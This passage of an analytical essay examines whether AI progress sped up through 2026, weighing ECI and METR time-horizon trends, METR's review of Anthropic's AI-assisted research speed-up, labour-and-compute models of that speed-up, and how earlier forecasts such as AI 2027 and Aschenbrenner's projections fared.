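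Results from 2026 also show a large gap between models' performance on gradable tasks and on other work. For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

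Models lag much further behind on physical tasks. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours on software tasks.

A low level of ability does not imply slow growth, and METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, starting from very different levels. There is no long series of results on tasks with hard-to-check answers that shows whether growth sped up there too in 2024. For now, the safest claim is that AI improved faster than its earlier trend on tasks with checkable answers. Developers deliberately targeted those tasks, which explains why the speed-up happened there. Because choosing what to work on is an ordinary human decision, a feedback loop is even less necessary as an explanation.

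### Whether it was a temporary catch-up

RL compute started from a small base, and its unusually fast growth could have ended as early as 2026. If that growth was the main cause of the speed-up, reasoning models' benchmark progress should have begun to slow by then.

The best ECI score has risen at a nearly constant rate since late 2024. It rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. This steady pace is also evidence against the steeper curves in Epoch AI's comparison, because accelerating progress should have produced a faster rise in the later period.

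From late 2025, AI systems were contributing more to research, at least at Anthropic, and their help could have hidden a slowdown in the gains from RL. These figures can therefore show that the faster pace lasted 21 months, but not that compute, data and human effort alone would have sustained it throughout.

### How well the old trend is known

Any claim about a speed-up also depends on the earlier pace, for which there is little data. The line for non-reasoning models is based on ten models. Scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain because those models were run on few of the tests in the index. In the data for the bent line, the interval is 82 to 110 for Gopher (December 2021) and 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 (March 2022).

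The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the starting point. Scores rose by about 10 points a year between Gopher and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only 5 a year between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the higher figure is closer to the long-run rate, the slow progress of 2023 was partly a lull, and some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 was a return to that rate.

Even 10 points a year is well below the later pace of 14 or 15, so a lull cannot explain the whole speed-up. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two segments, 6–11 and 13–18 points a year, do not overlap. The estimates allow a speed-up of between 1.3- and 3.1-fold. "Roughly doubled" fairly describes the middle of that range, but a speed-up of a third would also fit the data.

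### Jumps from single models

A trend can also break briefly when one developer releases a model well ahead of the rest. The best example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No model scored higher on the ECI until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and its lead of 0.3 points was far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

GPT-4's training run was about as large as the trend implied for its date. Unusually, OpenAI made most of the increase over GPT-3 in one step, and its competitors took about a year to follow. GPT-4 scored three points above the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to the non-reasoning models, equal to about six months of progress. By early 2024 the frontier had fallen below that line. Progress in the year after March 2023 was far slower than an extrapolation from GPT-4's leap would have predicted, and extrapolating from that pause would have missed the speed-up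 that followed.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which looked like another such leap. But Todd also cites outside estimates of about 161 on Epoch AI's index, which would put the model close to the trend.

Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and long independent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. But a reader of the essay pointed out that the estimate of 161 was itself a conversion of Anthropic's figures, so different tests cannot explain the contrast.

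The apparent size of a gain depends on the point of comparison. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, about two points below the industry's trend line. A score of 161 would be about one and a half points above the line. Anthropic would then have gained six points, or about five months of progress at the industry's pace, while the industry's frontier stayed near its trend. Todd adds that 161 is probably slightly too high because of a scaling error.

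Todd favoured two explanations for the jump, an unusually large training run and chance, and thought Anthropic catching up after falling behind may also have contributed. Todd also considered whether models had begun to learn general skills for long tasks, and whether AI tools had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company was progressing three times as fast. The tools' effect seemed too small for that, because the best outside estimate implied that they made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

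Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in late April, scored 161.7 against a trend of 160.1. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, against a trend of 162.0. Both scores are within the normal scatter around the trend. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities, but considered the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

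This pattern fits a single large step better than the start of ever-faster progress, though it does not fully rule out help from AI. METR later concluded that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed by the time Mythos Preview came out, so the model may partly have been an early sign of that speed-up.

#### The large jump expected in 2025

The leap in progress expected for 2025 did not happen. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. Developers were about to expand RL greatly and complete training runs much larger than GPT-4's. He thought that if both went well, the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by about August.

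GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the suite METR then used. Reaching eight hours from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024 would have required a doubling every two months or so, but the actual doubling time was a little over four months. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been about 50% faster than the historical average, and that much of this might have been a one-off gain with the release of o3 in April.

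Developers were increasing RL compute tenfold every few months, and the trend became steeper without a sudden leap. This counts against the claim that a fast-growing input produces dramatic results. The returns to each extra multiple of RL compute must have been modest, as they are for other forms of compute.

Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, which is past the eight-hour mark and only six months after GPT-5. Progress was slower than in Greenblatt's hypothetical leap but faster than the doubling time of about 170 days that Greenblatt expected after GPT-5.

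### The frontier in November 2026

No model released between mid-June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5's ECI score of 162.5, while the trend line rose to 164.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 169, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI had fitted its trend to record-setting models up to June. Extending that trend to the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November gives a score of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The new record was about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it, and at the top of the interval. METR (2026) likewise judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced alongside Fable 5.2, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

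One score at the edge of an interval could be chance, though a similar result from a second company makes that less likely. The rise from 162.5 to 174 took five months, almost twice the pace of the previous two years, but part of it was a rebound from the quiet summer. If this is another break in the trend, its cause will be much harder to identify than in 2024, because by autumn 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial part of the research at the company that set the record.

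## How much AI itself contributed to the speed-up since late 2025

The most direct evidence on what AI adds to AI research comes from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how fast the company's models were improving and why. The work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The records covered unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try itself. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), donors fund METR and it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

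Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### The measured speed-up

The published part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give speed-ups of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

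When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more unusual than it was.

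Some of the rise may have been a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's graph with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and a change of slope. Even with the jump included, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of the model. dprkay guesses that Anthropic was moving at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

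### Training compute and other causes

A company that keeps training larger models will improve at a steady pace, so larger models can explain the speed-up only if training compute started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's records of training compute for each stage of training and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the speed-up.

This seems to conflict with Todd's suspicion that Mythos Preview came from an unusually large training run. dprkay suggests that both could be true if Mythos Preview was on Anthropic's usual compute trend and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it.

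METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in the late-2025 speed-up. One candidate was hiring. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. In an April 2026 passage that the forum user andsoitis reposted, Anthropic attributed the faster progress it had seen to specific advances by human researchers, made without meaningful help from the models of the time.

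METR judged that by October 2026, AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80%. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

AI assists with AI research, but people are still in charge. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon be able to.

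### Subtracting AI's share

If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate, the increase is 0.9. AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, which leaves 0.18 for everything else. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

| Measured pace | Pace without AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase | Pace without AI, if AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.1× | 1.2× |
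| 1.9× | 1.2× | 1.45× |
| 2.8× | 1.4× | 1.9× |

The figure of 1.2 combines numbers for different periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% is AI's share a year later. If other causes mattered more at the start, AI's average share over the year was below 80%, and the pace without AI was somewhat higher than 1.2.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI contributed less than half of the speed-up. METR's finding about training compute does not show how much compute researchers had for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to give them more compute too, so they can test their extra ideas without waiting.

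Tadepalli uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers twice as fast and the company also doubles their compute, software progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised it by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, which is 46% of the increase.

The other 54%, the share from experiment compute, could all count as progress without a feedback loop, because a company can buy compute without any AI assistance. But Anthropic might have bought less if AI had not made its researchers fast enough to use it. The more this affected its purchases, the less sense it makes to divide the credit between AI and compute by percentage.

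### From double the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. The required speed-up is surprisingly large because researchers' work is only one of several things that drive capability.

The calculation starts from effective compute, whose growth on a logarithmic scale is the sum of two parts. Let a be the yearly growth from training compute and b the yearly growth from methods. If the total is to double while training compute grows as before, progress in methods has to speed up by a factor of:

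x = 2 + a / b

If compute and methods used to contribute equally, x is 3. If methods contributed twice as much as compute, x is 2.5. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Other plausible inputs give a higher x, such as about 3.5 if compute grows fivefold a year and methods add a factor of three. The step also assumes that methods improve independently of the size of training runs. If many gains appear only in larger runs, faster research cannot speed up those gains, and x has to be higher.

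Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate of progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

This step is sensitive to both of its assumptions. If labour had an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, because experiments were the main bottleneck, researchers would have to work about 10 to 39 times as fast. If the exponent were 0.5 but Anthropic had doubled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, 2 to 4.5 times the labour would be enough.

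Cotra then allows for research getting harder. Each improvement takes more work than the last, which hiring and growth in compute used to offset. When methods improve two to three times as fast, two to three years' worth of added difficulty builds up in a single year, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the required uplift is about ten, with wide uncertainty in both directions. How far it exceeds the starting range of four to nine depends on when AI began to make a difference and how quickly the easy improvements are running out, and outsiders can't measure either.

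An uplift of ten means that each researcher gets through ten days of work in a day, including the reading, thinking and meetings. This is usually a larger gain than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people rarely produce ten times as much as one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired.

The calculation also magnifies errors in the starting figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.72. Assuming that compute and methods contribute equally, and ignoring any increase in the difficulty of research, that requires about six times as much labour as before. If the true pace is 1.4, which is the estimate for all developers, AI's factor falls to 1.32 and the labour required to only 2.7 times the old level.

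### Direct evidence on researcher uplift

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa used the figure to estimate how much more research the company's staff were getting done. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI does nothing for the other half of their work. Kwa (2026) then gives their uplift as:

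8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time researchers spent coding. The result hardly depends on how well code and other work substitute for each other, because researchers move their time to whatever is holding them up. It depends more on whether the new code is worth less than the old. If AI mainly speeds up low-stakes code, the uplift is 2.3 to 2.7. If AI also needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the uplift is about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 for coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with it. Any help with the rest of a researcher's work would add to this.

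Applying Cotra's steps in reverse to Kwa's 2.8 gives a square root of about 1.7. If methods provide half of all progress, the overall pace then rises by about a third, which is close to the result for all developers and well short of a doubling. Kwa and Cotra can both be right only if AI's help grew very quickly between the spring and October or extended far beyond writing code.

Anthropic's staff believe that AI contributed to the speed-up. In informal Slack polls in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra notes that this closely matches the calculation's answer of ten. But staff voted by clicking emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

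People have misjudged how much AI speeds up their work before. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Part of this error came from inexperience with the tools, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff in 2026. METR has since been unable to repeat the trial because developers no longer want to work without AI.

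Survey results also depend on the question. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but thought the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The two measures can differ because doing a low-value task much faster adds little value.

In Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey, the median answer was a fourfold rise in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work at four times their normal speed. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. In that survey, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

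### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR's reasons for its 80% figure were also redacted, so outsiders cannot check it. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

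In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

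METR's independence was also limited. It depends on companies for this kind of access, and acknowledges that it could lose that access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Another explanation requires no contribution from AI. After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, that the industry-wide speed-up of 2024 was a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they began to rise about twice as fast. This change is visible in the ordinary ECI, without any internal data. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, about a year apart.

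Nobody attributes OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up should have a different cause, when Anthropic might just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either speed-up, so the same doubling in pace would also explain how it later took the lead.

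This is a serious alternative to METR's account. It predicts the size of the change, and it fits both the slow stretch before late 2025 and the lower estimate for all developers. In both accounts, causes other than AI mattered a great deal at first, but the accounts differ on what has kept the faster pace going. METR saw internal measures of reinforcement learning and still concluded that AI was causing most of the speed-up by October 2026, but it has not made its reasons public.

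If Anthropic's progress sped up because it started reinforcement learning late, it should speed up once and then hold a steady pace, as OpenAI's did. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep getting faster as the assistants improve, and other companies with equally good assistants should speed up too. OpenAI's above-trend score for GPT-6 Astra slightly favours AI assistance, but a few months of releases are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

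### What outsiders could see

The unreleased models in METR's report make it much harder to argue that the rate of AI progress has not changed, because they continue the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam claimed that AI progress showed no visible acceleration, which was defensible given the public record at the time. Mowshowitz never found the claim convincing, but accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a one-off step at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after.

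The report does not refute Naam's broader argument that AI's benchmark results are far ahead of its performance on real work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The pace of progress could have doubled on tasks that a computer can grade and barely changed on tasks that need judgement.

### A world without AI assistance

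The record up to 2024 shows how fast AI advanced without AI systems helping with the research. From late 2025 it no longer shows this, and no leading company can serve as a comparison because they all use such help. By dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, a researcher at the 90th percentile of usage there was using $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August 2026.

Without AI assistance, the pace would have been an estimated 1.1 to 1.45 times the old rate, based on the subtraction above for the two lower measured speeds. These estimates suggest that compute, data and human effort would at least have kept Anthropic on its earlier trend, but they are weak evidence that these inputs would have pushed it far beyond it.

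The true figure could be higher, because a company without AI assistants would have spent some of the money they cost on more staff and experiments. It could also be lower, because the assistants' success brought in revenue and investment that helped pay for Anthropic's actual staff and experiments.

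## How trend extrapolations and expert forecasts have fared

AI systems did little AI research before late 2025, so forecasts that came due by then show how well people anticipated progress from compute, data and human ideas. Most of these forecasts either rely on judgement or extend a curve fitted to past data. A few describe a scenario in which AI eventually speeds up its own development.

### The MATH forecasts

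In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks through the platform Hypermind. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 7%. The forecasters expected 52% by mid-2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly bold. Google's Minerva model nearly reached that level in June 2022, about three years early, with a score of 50.3%.

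Steinhardt's review, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), reports that AI systems achieved high scores in the first year that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. Progress fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which measured robustness, or how well image-recognition systems cope with deliberately distorted pictures.

Google built Minerva by further training an existing language model on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It had the model answer each question many times and chose the most common answer. No AI system helped to design Minerva in any important way. Forecasters failed to predict a large gain from better data and more computation per answer.

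Steinhardt then made personal forecasts for July 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Having just seen a large miss, Steinhardt was able to correct for it, at least when forecasting one year ahead.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in the subjects covered or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

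| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were far from independent. One mistaken belief about language models could have produced all four misses, so it is safer to treat them as one or two large errors. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. Google announced Minerva in the tournament's first month, so many participants could have known how badly the earlier MATH forecasts had gone.

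General caution about technology doesn't explain the result, since the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, so this result supports extrapolating trends in AI less than it might seem to.

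Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Javier Prieto reviewed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). The review cites an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased towards expecting faster progress than occurred.

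### The 2025 survey

Forecasters did better on a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. It asked for the best scores by the end of the year on five benchmarks related to AI research. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
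| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some respondents had assumed companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these might suggest their models were dangerous. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger, untested model might have scored higher.

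The 421 respondents were not typical. Most had found the survey through AI Digest, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts also covered only one year, and many already knew about OpenAI's o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% in December 2024. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after OpenAI announced o3. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year is weak evidence of who will be right over ten years.

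The survey's largest error was in forecasting revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have produced at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure.

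By contrast, respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and only about 0.6% did. Their accuracy on benchmark scores evidently did not extend to predicting what would follow from those scores.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI researchers, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it asked the panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

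Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days to the end of the year implies one doubling every:

255 / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 216 days

The experts' forecast matches almost exactly METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months. METR's later estimate for models released since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would have given a forecast of 5.8 hours. The experts' forecast therefore implied that the faster growth was over, whether or not they did this calculation.

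The experts expected still slower progress over the longer term. Even if the 80% horizon doubled every 216 days, it would reach eight hours in September 2027, but the experts' median forecast was 2030. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all desk work at a reasonable cost. The experts were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and people may be slow to agree.

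The experts' forecasts were much further off on research mathematics. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI solved one in September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median date was about 2054. Todd, a panel member who usually expected faster progress than the others, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

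Forecasting itself may be another case. In February 2026 the institute published the panel's predictions of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster predicted 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). By July AI had probably matched superforecasters, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

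These later forecasting errors are weaker evidence than those of 2022 about progress without a feedback loop, because AI's own help with research may explain part of them.

### Extrapolated curves

Time horizons also grew faster than the seven-month doubling trend implied. The best model's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes in early 2025. At one doubling every seven months, the best horizon would have reached an hour by the spring of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached three hours. METR's estimate of a 109-day doubling time for models released since 2024, measured on its older tasks, would have implied 3.7 hours. But nobody had that estimate in early 2025, because it depends partly on models released later.

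Benchmark scores need a different kind of curve, because they cannot exceed 100%. Todd admits to having overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters can allow for this by converting a score p into log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, the best FrontierMath score rose by 3.5 units during 2025, from 2% to 40.7%. Another nine months at the same pace would have brought it to 91%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%, whereas Todd had forecast 32% for the end of the year.

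But the same method gives only 55% if it starts from o3's 24%, which OpenAI announced a few weeks after the 2% score. The extrapolation therefore looks excellent or poor depending on which score it starts from, and there was no obvious reason in advance to prefer the earlier one.

#### Aschenbrenner's projection

The best-known forecast based on compute is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected that effective compute would grow by three to six orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with two to three coming from more training compute and one to three from better algorithms. He expected a further gain from "unhobbling", or removing obstacles that keep a model from using its abilities, for example by letting it reason at length or work as an agent. On this basis, he called it strikingly plausible that AI could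 do an AI researcher's job by 2027. The forecast does not rely on recursive self-improvement until then.

The compute projection has held up fairly well. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 used about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4, or 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. Even if the compute used in the largest training run grew by only 2.5× a year after July 2025, it would be 2.4 OOMs above GPT-4's by the end of 2027, within the projected range.

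Aschenbrenner also expected the largest cluster to contain roughly a million H100-equivalents around 2026 and ten million around 2028. Colossus 2 already has more than a million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to be the largest site at the start of 2028, but it would have to grow 2.7-fold during that year to reach ten million.

Capability did not follow from compute as this arithmetic suggests. Much of GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4 came from reasoning training, which is a form of unhobbling. Aschenbrenner had correctly named unhobbling as a source of progress but did not put it on the same scale as the others, so his projection was better as a list of causes than as a calculation. In METR's October 2026 assessment, AI still fell short of doing the researcher's job, with a little over a year left in the projection.

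### How often technologies leap ahead

Large departures from a trend are uncommon in the history of technology. The research group AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate (Katja Grace, *Discontinuous Progress in History*, 2020). They included the first transatlantic telegraph, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean, and the first nuclear weapons, which multiplied the energy released per kilogram of explosive.

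Ten in 37 overstates how often trends jump, because the group chose some of the trends hoping to find jumps. Many of the trends also cover a century or more, so the chance of a jump in any given year is small.

No model on the Epoch Capabilities Index has come close to jumping ten years ahead of trend. GPT-4 was about six months ahead of its trend, and GPT-5 was almost two years ahead of the trend for non-reasoning models. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, almost three times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

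The record of other technologies is a reason to doubt forecasts of an abrupt leap, but it has little bearing on whether a trend can become steeper, as AI's did in 2024. AI solved a famous mathematics problem 28 years earlier than researchers had expected, but no benchmark moved 28 years ahead of its trend. Most of that gap arose because researchers misjudged what a given level of ability would make possible.

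### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about a fictional company. In it, AI takes over programming early in 2027, then the rest of AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and found that overall progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

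| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% is an average by category, which the group used because seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about compute. A simple mean of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

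One result also depends on which version of the forecast is graded. The 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace on the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace that the group's model should have shown.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in compute and the number of researchers to slow, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

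In August 2026 the group raised its grade to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for its calculations. Not all of this increase reflects faster progress, because the group had dropped its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had fared badly, and some old compute predictions, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, far below the roughly $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by then, according to Todd.

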